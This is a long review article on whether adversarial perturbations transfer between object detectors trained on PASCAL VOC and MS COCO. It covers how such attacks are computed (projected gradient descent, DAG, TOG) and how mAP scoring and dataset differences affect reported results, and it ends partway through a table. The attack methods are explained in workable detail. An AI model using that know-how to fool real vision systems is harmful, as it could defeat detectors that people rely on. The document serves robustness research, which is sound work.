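# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between PASCAL VOC and MS COCO object detectors

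## Detectors, perturbations and the two benchmarks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually unnoticeable to people, that is computed to make a vision model get the image wrong. Object detectors, the models that find and name the things in a photograph, are vulnerable to such changes. Researchers mostly study these perturbations on two public collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, which differ in size, in the categories they label and in how crowded their scenes are. A perturbation computed using one collection may therefore be less effective against a detector trained on the other. Transfer between the two has some practical importance because attackers rarely know which photographs a deployed detector was trained on.

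### What a detector puts out

An image classifier assigns one or more categories to a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list of objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each object with five numbers: two for the position of a rectangular box, two for its height and width, and one for the category of the object inside. Many detectors add a confidence score for each category, and some add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Most detectors begin with a backbone, a network that turns pixels into features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. Developers usually pretrain the backbone on another dataset, often the classification dataset ImageNet. The main families of detector differ in how they use these features.

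One-stage detectors, such as SSD and YOLO, predict boxes and categories in a single pass. Many start from anchor boxes, preset rectangles of several shapes and sizes spread over the image, and learn how to shift and resize each one. Neighbouring anchors often produce boxes for the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same category that overlap it heavily.

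Two-stage detectors, of which *Faster R-CNN* (2015) is the standard example, first use a small network to propose regions that probably contain an object. A second network then classifies the object in each region and refines its bounding box.

Transformer detectors are more recent, and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) identifies the Detection Transformer (DETR) as the first. Its encoder relates every part of the image to every other part, and its decoder then outputs all the boxes at once. During training, an algorithm matches each labelled object to exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to report the same object twice. DETR therefore needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression.

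### Computing a perturbation

Training adjusts a detector's weights to make a number called the loss small. A detector's loss usually adds up three errors: the wrong category, the wrong objectness and a box in the wrong place. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large. With x for the image, y for the correct boxes and categories, θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, the task is:

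maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, for example 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nguyen and colleagues state the problem more generally, as minimising an adversarial loss chosen by the attacker. The loss determines what kind of error the detector makes. Lowering objectness makes objects disappear from the output, raising it adds objects that are not there, and raising the score of a wrong category makes the detector mislabel an object, such as a dog as a cat.

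Attackers usually use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. If four pixel values are 120, 64, 200 and 31, and their gradients are +0.03, −0.01, +0.002 and −0.04, an attacker using a step of 2 adds 2 where the gradient is positive and subtracts 2 where it is negative. This changes the values to 122, 62, 202 and 29 and raises the loss by approximately 2 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.04), or 0.164. If the attacker instead made random changes of the same size, some would raise the loss and others would lower it, so most of the effect would cancel.

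Changing four pixels makes a small difference, but a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels in three colours has 562,500 values. Even if the average size of the gradient were only 0.00001, the same step of 2 would raise the loss by about 11 on this approximation. The approximation holds only for small changes, so attackers generally take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. If the first pixel keeps increasing, it reaches 130 after five steps, the limit for a budget of 10. A sixth step would take it to 132, so the procedure, called projected gradient descent, sets it back to 130.

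### Surrogates, victims and the kinds of perturbation

The gradient step requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can query the victim, the model they want to fool, and use its outputs to craft the perturbation. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that relies on the scores a detector returns. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and feed the result to the victim. A perturbation computed on the surrogate transfers if it also harms a different victim.

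Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category between white-box and black-box, for attackers with partial knowledge. They class an attack as grey-box if it still works when the training dataset or backbone changes, and as black-box if it still works against a different detection algorithm. This ordering implies that transfer to a new algorithm is harder, which only experiments can settle. Under the simpler definition, where black-box means that the attacker does not know the victim's weights, all of these attacks are black-box.

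The perturbation in the worked example is image-specific, meaning the attacker computes a new one for each picture. A dataset affects such an attack mainly through the surrogate, whose weights depend on the photographs it was trained on.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker optimises it over a whole training set to raise the loss on most of the images, so the dataset shapes the pattern directly as well as through the surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues note that attackers typically learn such patterns from images resembling the ones they will later attack. They also rate image-specific perturbations as generally more effective, though a universal one needs no further computation once learned.

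A perturbation generator is a network trained on a dataset to output a perturbation for any image in one pass, so each image gets its own perturbation without a separate optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a measurement in which a generator called UEA took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while several attacks that optimise a perturbation for each image took from one minute to more than ten. Generators are also used to attack image classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families, one of which is generation.

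An attacker using an adversarial patch covers part of the image with a visible pattern and can change the pixels there by any amount, rather than staying within a small budget. In one example from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches*, a printed patch 160 pixels wide changed YOLO's top prediction from bicycle (confidence 0.95) to motorbike (0.36). In another, a 60-pixel digital patch changed the prediction from boat (0.91) to cat (0.92). Patches matter for physical attacks because a person can print one and stick it on an object, but patch results cannot be converted into results for faint perturbations spread over the whole image.

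### Scoring a detector

To know how much damage an attack does, researchers need a score for the detector before and after. The standard one is mean average precision, or mAP, and it starts from the overlap between a predicted box and the box a human annotator drew. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, define it as:

overlap = area of the intersection of the two boxes ÷ area of their union

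A detection of the right category counts as correct if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Everingham and colleagues deliberately set that threshold low because annotators cannot draw consistent boxes around, say, a person with arms and legs spread. If a detector reports the same object five times, one detection counts as correct and the other four count as false.

The scorer then ranks all detections of a category by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). Average precision summarises the resulting curve in one number. In 2007 the VOC organisers averaged the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, and from 2010 they used every point on the curve. Averaging over the categories gives mean average precision (mAP). An attack can reduce mAP by making objects disappear, which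 lowers recall, by adding confident false boxes, which lowers precision, or by changing an object's category, which lowers both.

COCO's main score is stricter than VOC's. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) explains that VOC uses a single overlap threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the intersection is 8,000 pixels and the union is 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. VOC's rule accepts this detection, but under COCO's rule it passes only at the four thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65 and fails at the other six. An attack that only shifted boxes by this much could noticeably lower the COCO-style score without changing the VOC-style one.

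The two scores differ widely even without an attack. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, reports 35.9% on COCO by the VOC-style score and 19.7% by the averaged one, for the same model on the same images. A loss of ten points would be 28% of the higher figure and 51% of the lower. Comparisons between experiments should therefore use the relative drop, which is the clean score minus the attacked score, divided by the clean score. Even this is reliable only when both experiments use the same thresholds. The term "mAP" is also ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for the score averaged over thresholds, while many other papers use it for the VOC-style score at 0.5.

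### PASCAL VOC and MS COCO

VOC grew out of a yearly competition that ran from 2005 to 2012. It began with four categories and reached its final twenty in 2007: seven kinds of vehicle, six household objects, six animals and people. The organisers took the 2007 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, by searching for keywords related to each category. They used broad keywords, so that "living room" would bring in chairs and sofas among other furniture and "town centre" would bring in cars in traffic. Out of 500,000 downloaded images, annotators considered 44,269 and kept 9,963. Christmas trees are overrepresented in the 2007 set because the organisers searched in January and Flickr returned recent pictures first. People make up more than a third of the labelled objects (9,218 of 24,640).

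*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports 11,540 training and validation images and 31,561 objects for 2012. Researchers often pool the 2007 and 2012 sets for training and call the result "07+12". Annotators marked some objects as difficult because they were tiny, blurred or recognisable only from their surroundings, and the official scoring ignores these.

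In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted a harder dataset than VOC, with everyday scenes where objects were half hidden or off to one side. They also took their images from Flickr. A search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which tended to return images with many other objects as well. To choose categories, they combined VOC's list with common words for visible objects and the things that children aged four to eight named when asked to list everything they could see. They settled on 91 categories and released labels for 80. Among others, they dropped hats and shoes because there were too many of them, and doors and windows because people could not label them consistently.

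Lin and colleagues included all twenty VOC categories among COCO's 80 for compatibility. Four have different names in COCO, where aeroplane is airplane, motorbike is motorcycle, sofa is couch and TV/monitor is tv. The other sixty COCO categories, such as elephant, fork and traffic light, have no counterpart in VOC, so a detector trained on VOC learns to treat those objects as background.

The two datasets also differ greatly in object size. In *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Mun, Lee and colleagues (2023) sorted objects by the number of pixels they cover, counting those under 32 × 32 pixels as small and those of 96 × 96 or more as large. The table gives the share of objects by size in the validation images, using the 2012 segmentation set for VOC. It also includes the image and object counts from the datasets' own papers and the per-image comparison by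 Lin and colleagues.

| | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,963 (2007); 11,540 (2012, without test set) | 328,000 collected; 123,287 in the 2014 training and validation sets |
| Labelled objects | 24,640 (2007); 31,561 (2012, without test set) | 2.5 million; 886,000 in the 2014 training and validation sets |
| Categories | 20 | 80 released, of 91 |
| Objects per image | 2.3 | 7.7 |
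| Categories per image | fewer than 2 | 3.5 |
| Images with only one category | over 60% | 10% |
| Small objects | 18.2% | 43.7% |
| Medium objects | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Large objects | 49.0% | 24.3% |

The retrospective's totals for 2012 give 2.7 objects per image, slightly more than the 2.3 from Lin and colleagues, who count only about 27,000 boxes in VOC and may have left out the difficult objects. The size figures look reliable. *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) gives nearly the same split for COCO's training images, with 41.43% of objects small. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) also finds many more small objects in COCO than in VOC, and it measures boxes as a share of the image area, so a difference in resolution alone cannot explain the gap.

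Detectors trained on one dataset have had mixed results on the other. Lin and colleagues tested a deformable parts model, a type of detector from before deep learning. The version trained on VOC scored 29.6 on VOC and 16.9 on COCO, while the version trained on a sample of COCO scored 26.8 on VOC and 19.1 on COCO. On each dataset, the version trained on it scored higher. A year later, *Faster R-CNN* reported that a model trained only on COCO, with the sixty extra categories ignored, scored 76.1% on the VOC 2007 test, compared with 73.2% for a model trained on pooled VOC images. This is probably because COCO has many more training photographs. What a detector learns from COCO about buses and horses evidently also helps it on VOC, but these results are for clean images and don't show how attacks transfer.

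Several of these differences could affect a perturbation. One trained on VOC to suppress twenty categories has not been trained directly on the other sixty, and one trained on COCO may be partly optimized for categories that a VOC detector cannot report. COCO's scenes are fuller, so an attack has more objects to hide within the same perturbation budget. These scenes also provide more varied training data for a universal perturbation or a generator, and contain more information about which categories appear together, which some detectors and attacks exploit.

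Small objects could be either harder or easier to attack than large ones. A small object covers at most about a thousand pixels, which leaves little room on the object itself for the effect of a faint perturbation to build up. But detectors already detect small objects less reliably. *Augmentation for small object detection* examined the anchors of Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, and found that the best-matching anchor overlapped a small COCO object by only 0.29 on average, against 0.66 for a large one.

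The source of the photographs probably matters less, because both datasets draw on amateur pictures from the same website and differ mainly in what the collectors searched for. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that generally did more damage on INRIA, a pedestrian dataset with fairly plain backgrounds, than on COCO. It attributes the gap to COCO's more varied categories and more complex scenes. Because COCO has both properties, the comparison cannot separate their effects. VOC lies between INRIA and COCO on both.

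## What "cross-dataset" means in the experiments

Researchers use "cross-dataset" and "cross-domain" for several different tests. An attack involves three sets of photographs, which can come from different datasets: those used to train the surrogate, those used to train the victim and those the attacker perturbs. Some experiments change the dataset for only one of these sets and others change it for all three, so a high success rate can mean different things.

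### Four different tests

In a retrained-victim test, the attacker uses the surrogate to perturb an image, then feeds the perturbed image to a victim trained on other data. Ideally the two models have the same architecture, so that only the training data differs. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran tests of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, using detectors trained on different parts of VOC.

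In a new-images test, the victim stays the same and the attacker perturbs photographs from a dataset the victim was not trained on. For example, a COCO-trained detector might receive perturbed VOC photographs. If the surrogate was also trained on COCO, it and the victim still share training data, so the test only shows whether the attack works on unfamiliar pictures.

In a full-swap test, the attacker trains a perturbation generator on one dataset, against a surrogate detector trained on the same dataset. The attacker then uses the generator to perturb photographs from the other dataset and feeds them to a victim detector trained on that second dataset. Of these tests, this one is closest to the situation of an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training data.

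A classifier-to-detector test is a full swap in which the surrogate is a classifier and the victim is a detector. The surrogate is usually a multi-label classifier, which names all the object categories in an image but does not locate the objects. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) reports both this test and a full swap between multi-label classifiers.

The table gives one example of each.

| Test | Surrogate | Images attacked | Victim |
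|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained victim | VOC detector | the same images for both models | COCO detector |
| New images | COCO detector | VOC | COCO detector |
| Full swap | VOC model, plus a generator trained on VOC | COCO | COCO model of the same type |
| Classifier to detector | VOC classifier, plus a generator trained on VOC | COCO | COCO detector |

Some experiments only partly fit. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) describes a test that attacked three COCO detectors with perturbations made on small surrogate classifiers, which were trained on CIFAR-10 and other classification datasets. The test didn't use VOC, so it doesn't show how VOC and COCO differ. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021) uses both benchmarks but doesn't test transfer between them. It reports one set of transfer results on VOC, where all the detectors were trained on VOC,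 and a separate set on COCO.

A paper's terminology is not enough to tell which test it ran. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues defines "cross-training-dataset" transfer as the case where the target model was trained on a different dataset, which makes it a retrained-victim test. They list it alongside transfer to a different image, resolution, backbone and detection algorithm. Their list has no entry for a new-images test in which the attacker computes a fresh perturbation for every picture, and a full swap combines several entries. The definition also doesn't require the two datasets to differ by much. A detector trained on VOC 2007 and one trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 together would qualify, although the second training set contains the first. The survey's experiments use only COCO-trained detectors and COCO images, so they do not measure this kind of transfer.

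In *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) name their tests by what the attacker does not know. A "black-box" attacker has not seen the victim model, a "strict black-box" attacker has not seen the victim's dataset either, and an "extreme black-box" attacker does not know the victim's task. The strict test is a full swap between multi-label classifiers.

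### Measuring what the change does

Raw mAP is a poor way to compare attacks on VOC with attacks on COCO because detectors' scores on the two datasets differ even before an attack. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) reports much lower mAP on COCO than on VOC and attributes this to COCO being the harder dataset.

Comparing final mAP scores can lead to a different conclusion from comparing the share of clean mAP an attack removes. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) perturbed images against the detector RetinaNet and tested them on Swin-T, a detector built on a transformer backbone. The attack reduced Swin-T's mAP by 59% on VOC, from 53.35 to 21.97, and by 51% on COCO, from 32.47 to 16.00. It was therefore stronger on VOC, even though Swin-T's final mAP was higher there.

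Those percentages are relative drops, which correct for the different starting scores. Nguyen and colleagues use the same measure, which they call "percentage drop in mAP", because even two copies of one architecture can have different clean scores if their pretrained weights come from different software libraries. They leave out the fooling rate, the share of images on which an attack succeeds, because each paper defines success differently.

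Using relative drop does not remove every difference between the benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues tested 26 detectors and found that attacks hurt detection of small objects most. Older detectors such as Faster R-CNN lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more on small objects than on larger ones. COCO has a much larger share of small objects than VOC, so an attack could cause a larger relative drop on COCO even if it transferred equally well to both.

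The relative drop gives the damage an attack does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset. For that, the experiment needs a second attack to compare with:

cost of the dataset change = victim's score under an attack learned on the other dataset − victim's score under the same attack learned on its own dataset

Suppose a COCO detector scores 60 on clean images, 20 under an attack learned on COCO and 26 under the same attack learned on VOC. Subtracting the COCO-attack score from the VOC-attack score gives a gap of 6 points. A positive gap means that changing the dataset weakened the attack, and a negative gap means that it strengthened it. A weakened attack can still be very damaging. Here the attack learned on VOC lowers the clean score by 57%, compared with 67% for the one learned on COCO. Both attacked scores come from the same victim and the same images, so differences in benchmark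 difficulty cancel out. Comparing the gaps of a VOC victim and a COCO victim requires first dividing each gap by that victim's clean score.

The comparison attack must also be black-box. If the attacker learns it on the victim itself, the measured drop in attack success comes from losing access to the victim's exact weights as well as from changing datasets, so it will usually overstate the effect of the dataset change. A better comparison learns the attack on another model with the same architecture as the surrogate, trained on the victim's dataset. Testing on new images doesn't measure the effect of changing datasets, because it changes neither the surrogate's training data nor the victim's.

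### Other differences that affect the result

Even a full swap with a proper comparison attack may not isolate the effect of the dataset. Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, so a VOC detector and a COCO detector may have begun with identical backbone weights. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer between models with the same type of backbone, even when the backbones differ in depth or the task changes from object detection to segmentation, where a model labels individual pixels. An attack that transfers from VOC to COCO may therefore rely on features that both detectors inherited from ImageNet pretraining. This would make transfer across datasets look easier than it would be between models with nothing in common.

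Developers can also train a detector on COCO and then fine-tune it on VOC. A paper might call the result a VOC detector, but it has also learned from COCO's photographs and labels. If the attacker's surrogate trained on COCO, the two models share much of their training, and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer between datasets. To interpret a result, a reader needs the full training history of both models, including any pretraining datasets.

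The overlap in categories also makes the test easier for the attacker. An attacker who learns to hide people or cars on one dataset has trained on objects that the other dataset also labels. The overlap helps more when transferring from COCO to VOC than from VOC to COCO, because VOC has no labels for most of COCO's categories.

Resizing can weaken a perturbation or add damage of its own. If neighbouring pixels carry changes of +10 and −10, halving the image's width by averaging each pair cancels the changes, while a smoother pattern would survive. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) treats transfer between image sizes as a separate kind, called cross-resolution, because detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN accept images of different sizes. Both papers by Aich and colleagues resize all images to 224 by 224 pixels, which shrinks an object 32 pixels wide in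 a 640-pixel-wide photograph to about 11 pixels. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* instead describes resizing each COCO image to 512 by 512, perturbing it and restoring its original shape.

Clean images should go through the same resizing as attacked images, or lost detail will count as damage from the attack. This may have happened in the detector tests in *GAMA*. Aich and colleagues report a clean score of 58.2% for Faster R-CNN on COCO, almost the same as the 58.1% that Nguyen and colleagues report for the same model and backbone, which suggests that the clean score may come from full-size images. If so, the relative drops are somewhat too large. The measured effect of changing datasets is less affected, because it compares two attacked scores that both include the resizing.

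Perturbation budgets also differ between papers. The two papers by Aich and colleagues use 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, while *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* uses 15. *Corrupting Attention* uses 8 and compares its attack with published ones, including one whose budget was about 2.5 times larger. Xie and colleagues set no fixed limit and measured the size of the perturbation afterwards.

The number of steps matters even when the budget is the same. Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack at most ten steps. With the same budget of 10, TOG reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 17% in one step and by 56% in ten. The patch attack DPatch reduced mAP by only 6% in ten steps, but its designers had used between 1,000 and 20,000. Comparing an attack learned on VOC with one learned on COCO is therefore fair only if both have the same budget and amount of optimisation.

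### The Distortion-Aware attack

These tests are easy to confuse. Pham and colleagues' December 2024 study ran a new-images test on VOC but called it "cross-domain" validation, so its average success rate of 99% can be mistaken for almost perfect transfer from COCO to VOC.

The attack is image-specific. The attacker first runs the surrogate on a clean photograph and builds a mask from the boxes it predicts. The attacker then computes the gradient of the surrogate's whole loss, which covers category, box position and confidence, and updates the image:

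new image = current image + step size × gradient × mask

Pixels outside the boxes don't change. Inside the boxes, pixels with larger gradients change more, whereas the usual method changes every pixel by the same amount in each step. The attacker runs the detector again, builds a new mask from the remaining boxes and repeats the update. The process ends when the detector finds nothing or when the attack reaches a chosen success rate, level of distortion or maximum number of iterations.

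Removing every detection with a confidence above 0.50 took 90 iterations in one example and about 580 in another, where the box around an orange lay inside the box around a person.

Pham and colleagues define distortion as 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation between the original and perturbed images. This correlation measures how closely the pixel values in the two images rise and fall together around their averages, so identical images have a correlation of 1 and a distortion of 0. Unlike a budget, distortion doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. Adding 50 to every pixel value would leave distortion at 0, provided that no value passed 255, because the average would also rise by 50. The attack does not do this, but the example shows that a distortion level cannot be converted into a budget such as 10.

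The amount of distortion also varies with the surrogate. YOLOv8 is a one-stage detector that comes in five sizes. On a photograph of a bear, the attack needed a distortion of 0.0004 to fool the smallest model (YOLOv8n) and 0.0564, more than a hundred times as much, to fool the largest (YOLOv8x). Perturbations computed on YOLOv8x generally transferred best. Pham and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing more general perturbations, but these perturbations may have transferred better simply because they were stronger.

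The main experiments used eight detectors, all trained on COCO: the five YOLOv8 models, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Swin-T. Pham and colleagues used each detector in turn as the surrogate and tested the perturbed images on all eight. They did this once with COCO 2017 validation images and once with VOC 2012 validation images. The table gives the results for Swin-T as the victim, with relative drops calculated from the published scores.

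| Surrogate | mAP on COCO images | Relative drop | mAP on VOC images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 32.47 | – | 53.35 | – |
| YOLOv8n | 17.22 | 47.0% | 1.03 | 98.1% |
| YOLOv8s | 13.66 | 57.9% | 0.95 | 98.2% |
| YOLOv8m | 10.69 | 67.1% | 0.87 | 98.4% |
| YOLOv8l | 10.18 | 68.6% | 0.75 | 98.6% |
| YOLOv8x | 8.57 | 73.6% | 0.67 | 98.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 12.70 | 60.9% | 17.23 | 67.7% |
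| RetinaNet | 16.00 | 50.7% | 21.97 | 58.8% |
| Swin-T itself (white-box) | 0.10 | 99.7% | 0.18 | 99.7% |

The paper's text gives the success rate against Swin-T on VOC as 73.61%, but also reports that mAP fell from 53.35 to 0.67, which is a drop of 98.7%. The 73.61% figure was mistakenly repeated from the COCO result, where mAP fell from 32.47 to 8.57.

The 99% average covers only perturbations computed on YOLOv8x. Both this average and the corresponding COCO average of 86.6% include YOLOv8x attacking itself. Leaving out this white-box case lowers the COCO average to 84.7% and barely changes the VOC average. More importantly, every surrogate and victim in both experiments was trained on COCO, so neither experiment tested a victim trained on VOC. The 99% shows that COCO-trained detectors remain vulnerable to other COCO-trained detectors' perturbations when the photographs come from VOC.

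Even that result needs some caution, because the size of the effect depends heavily on the surrogate. When Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet or Swin-T was the surrogate, moving from COCO images to VOC images changed the relative drop by less than 9 percentage points in 20 of the 21 pairings with another victim, and raised it by 14 points in the remaining one. With YOLOv8n as the surrogate, the same move raised the drop by 51 points for Swin-T and from 26% to 98% for YOLOv8x. It is unclear why VOC photographs would help YOLO surrogates so much more than the others. Higher distortion in the YOLO runs on VOC could explain it, but the published results do not give the distortion for each run.

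The scoring may also exaggerate the damage. Both experiments used a confidence threshold of 0.50, so a correct detection whose confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.45 would no longer count. Standard mAP also ranks low-confidence detections, so this one could still count toward the score.

The paper is inconsistent about what it tested. Its experiments section describes testing COCO-trained models on adversarial images made from the VOC validation set, and the published scores match this description. Its discussion instead describes adversarial examples generated on COCO that stayed effective when tested on VOC. A reader who saw only the discussion could easily mistake the experiment for a full swap.

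A similar problem affects the paper's comparison with DAG, the attack by Xie and colleagues. Pham and colleagues report drops of 74% to 84% for their own attack on three detectors and 16% for DAG. They describe their images as coming from VOC, but their scores under attack are those from the COCO experiment. The DAG figure comes from an attack on a different detector, R-FCN, using VOC images, and the two attacks had no common budget. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is not good evidence that the newer attack transfers better.

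## The case that shared training data decides transfer

Detectors learn what objects look like from their training photographs, so two detectors trained on the same photographs may share weaknesses. The strongest version of this view is that the overlap between two detectors' training images determines how well perturbations transfer between them.

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), a study of classifiers for sensor data, proposes that perturbations transfer through non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can change. If most cows in a training set stand on grass of a certain texture, a detector may learn to use that texture as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can alter the texture without anyone noticing. Another detector trained on the same photographs has probably learned to use the texture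 too, while one trained on different photographs may not have.

If shared training data decides transfer, perturbations should transfer better between detectors trained on a larger share of the same photographs, and poorly between detectors trained on entirely different ones. Different teams collected VOC and COCO years apart, so the datasets probably share few photographs, if any. Attacks would then transfer poorly between detectors trained on the two datasets.

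### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues tested part of this on VOC in 2017, using an image-specific attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). They applied it to Faster R-CNN, which classifies each proposed region separately, and tried to make all the classifications wrong at once.

The attacker first collects the proposals to attack. Faster R-CNN normally keeps about 300 per image after non-maximum suppression. Attacking only those is not enough, because the perturbed image produces slightly different proposals, which the detector may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the overlap at which suppression deletes a proposal from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000. Most new proposals then lie within a few pixels of one already attacked. Of these 3,000, the attacker keeps only proposals that overlap a labelled object by more than 0.1 and score above 0.1 for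 that object's category.

Each proposal then gets a wrong label. For every image, the attacker shuffles the list of categories at random so that none stays in its own place. If the shuffle sends "dog" to "train", the attacker tries to turn every dog proposal in that image into a train. The loss adds up how far the detector still is from these wrong answers:

loss = sum over proposals of (score for the correct category − score for the assigned wrong category)

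A proposal that scores 8 for dog and 2 for train adds 6 to the loss. The attacker changes the image to reduce the total loss, which lowers the correct scores and raises the wrong ones. Each step counts only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, so the attacker stops working on a proposal once "dog" is no longer its top category.

For the update, the attacker adds up the gradients of (wrong score − correct score) over the remaining proposals and rescales the total:

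step = 0.5 × summed gradient ÷ largest absolute value in the summed gradient

If the summed gradient at three pixel values is 0.08, −0.02 and 0.004, those values change by 0.5, −0.125 and 0.025. Projected gradient descent would usually change all three by the same amount. The attack stops when every proposal is misclassified or after 150 steps. It took fewer than 50 steps on average.

The perturbations were very faint. For a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007, they typically changed a pixel by about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255, with its three colour channels combined. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of these perturbations, mAP fell only from 58.70% to 58.33%, so the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its size.

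### How DAG transferred

Xie and colleagues used Faster R-CNN with two backbones, ZFNet and the deeper VGG-16. For each backbone, they used one copy trained on VOC 2007 and another trained on the pooled 2007 and 2012 images. They also tested the perturbations on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, also trained on the pooled images. The table gives mAP (%) on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007.

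| Perturbations from | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, pooled | VGG, 2007 | VGG, pooled | R-FCN-50 | R-FCN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, pooled | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG, pooled | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |

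Perturbations from the 2007 ZFNet model reduced the pooled model's mAP by 64%, from 61.07% to 22.15%. Perturbations from the pooled model reduced the 2007 model's mAP by 78%, from 58.70% to 13.14%. The VGG models show the same asymmetry, with drops of 33% and 54% respectively.

The asymmetry fits the view that shared data decides transfer. The pooled set's 16,551 images include the 5,011 from 2007, so the pooled surrogate was trained on all of the 2007 victim's images, while the 2007 surrogate was trained on only 30% of the pooled victim's. But the pooled surrogate also had three times as much training data, and its perturbations were about an eighth larger, either of which could have made its attack stronger.

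These conditions are also easy for an attacker, because one training set contains the other and the categories are identical. A footnote in the paper describes a harder test. Xie and colleagues trained a ZFNet detector on the 2012 validation images, which share no photographs with the 2007 model's training set. Perturbations from the 2007 model still reduced the new detector's mAP from 56.03% to 25.40%, a relative drop of 55%. The reverse attack reduced the 2007 model's mAP from 58.70% to 30.41%, a relative drop of 48%.

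The 2007 ZFNet model is the victim in two of these tests. It lost 78% of its mAP to perturbations from a surrogate trained on all of its training photographs, and 48% to perturbations from one trained on none of them. Shared photographs may explain much of that difference, although the first surrogate's larger training set probably explains some of it. But more than half of the damage remained when the two models shared no training photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view.

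Perturbations can transfer poorly even between models trained on the same images. The ZFNet and VGG models were both trained on VOC 2007, yet perturbations from the ZFNet model reduced the VGG model's mAP by less than 5%. Across all pairings with different backbones, the drop was between 3% and 8%. DAG stops once it fools the surrogate, so a stronger attack might have transferred better in these cases.

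Xie and colleagues did more damage by adding together perturbations from different models. The sum of the two pooled models' perturbations reduced R-FCN-50's score from 76.40% to 63.93%, a larger loss than their separate losses combined. They also attacked segmentation networks, which they scored by mean overlap between predicted and true regions. Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between two AlexNet-based networks trained on different sets of 9,610 and 10,582 images, lowering scores from about 48 to 8 or lower. Perturbations also transferred between tasks when the backbone was the same. On a set of 687 images, perturbations from a VGG segmentation network reduced the 2007 VGG detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33%.

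### TOG and a direct test of overlap

Two later studies of shared training data use a different attack, Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), which Chow, Liu and colleagues introduced in *TOG* (2020). The attacker chooses a list of detections for the detector to output, then uses projected gradient descent to lower the detector's ordinary loss, calculated with that list as the ground truth.

The attacker can make objects vanish by using an empty list of detections as the target, or change their labels by using the detector's own boxes with wrong categories. The wrong category can be the second most probable one for each object, which is a small change, or the least probable one. To fabricate objects, the attacker raises the loss on the detector's own output, which fills the image with false boxes. A universal version of the attack makes objects vanish with one fixed pattern learned from 12,800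 training images.

Chow and colleagues attacked two YOLOv3 detectors with the Darknet-53 backbone, one trained on VOC and one on COCO. They used a budget of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ten steps of 2 for the image-specific attacks. The results in the table are mAP (%).

| Attack | VOC detector | COCO detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 83.43 | 54.89 |
| Vanishing | 0.31 | 0.51 |
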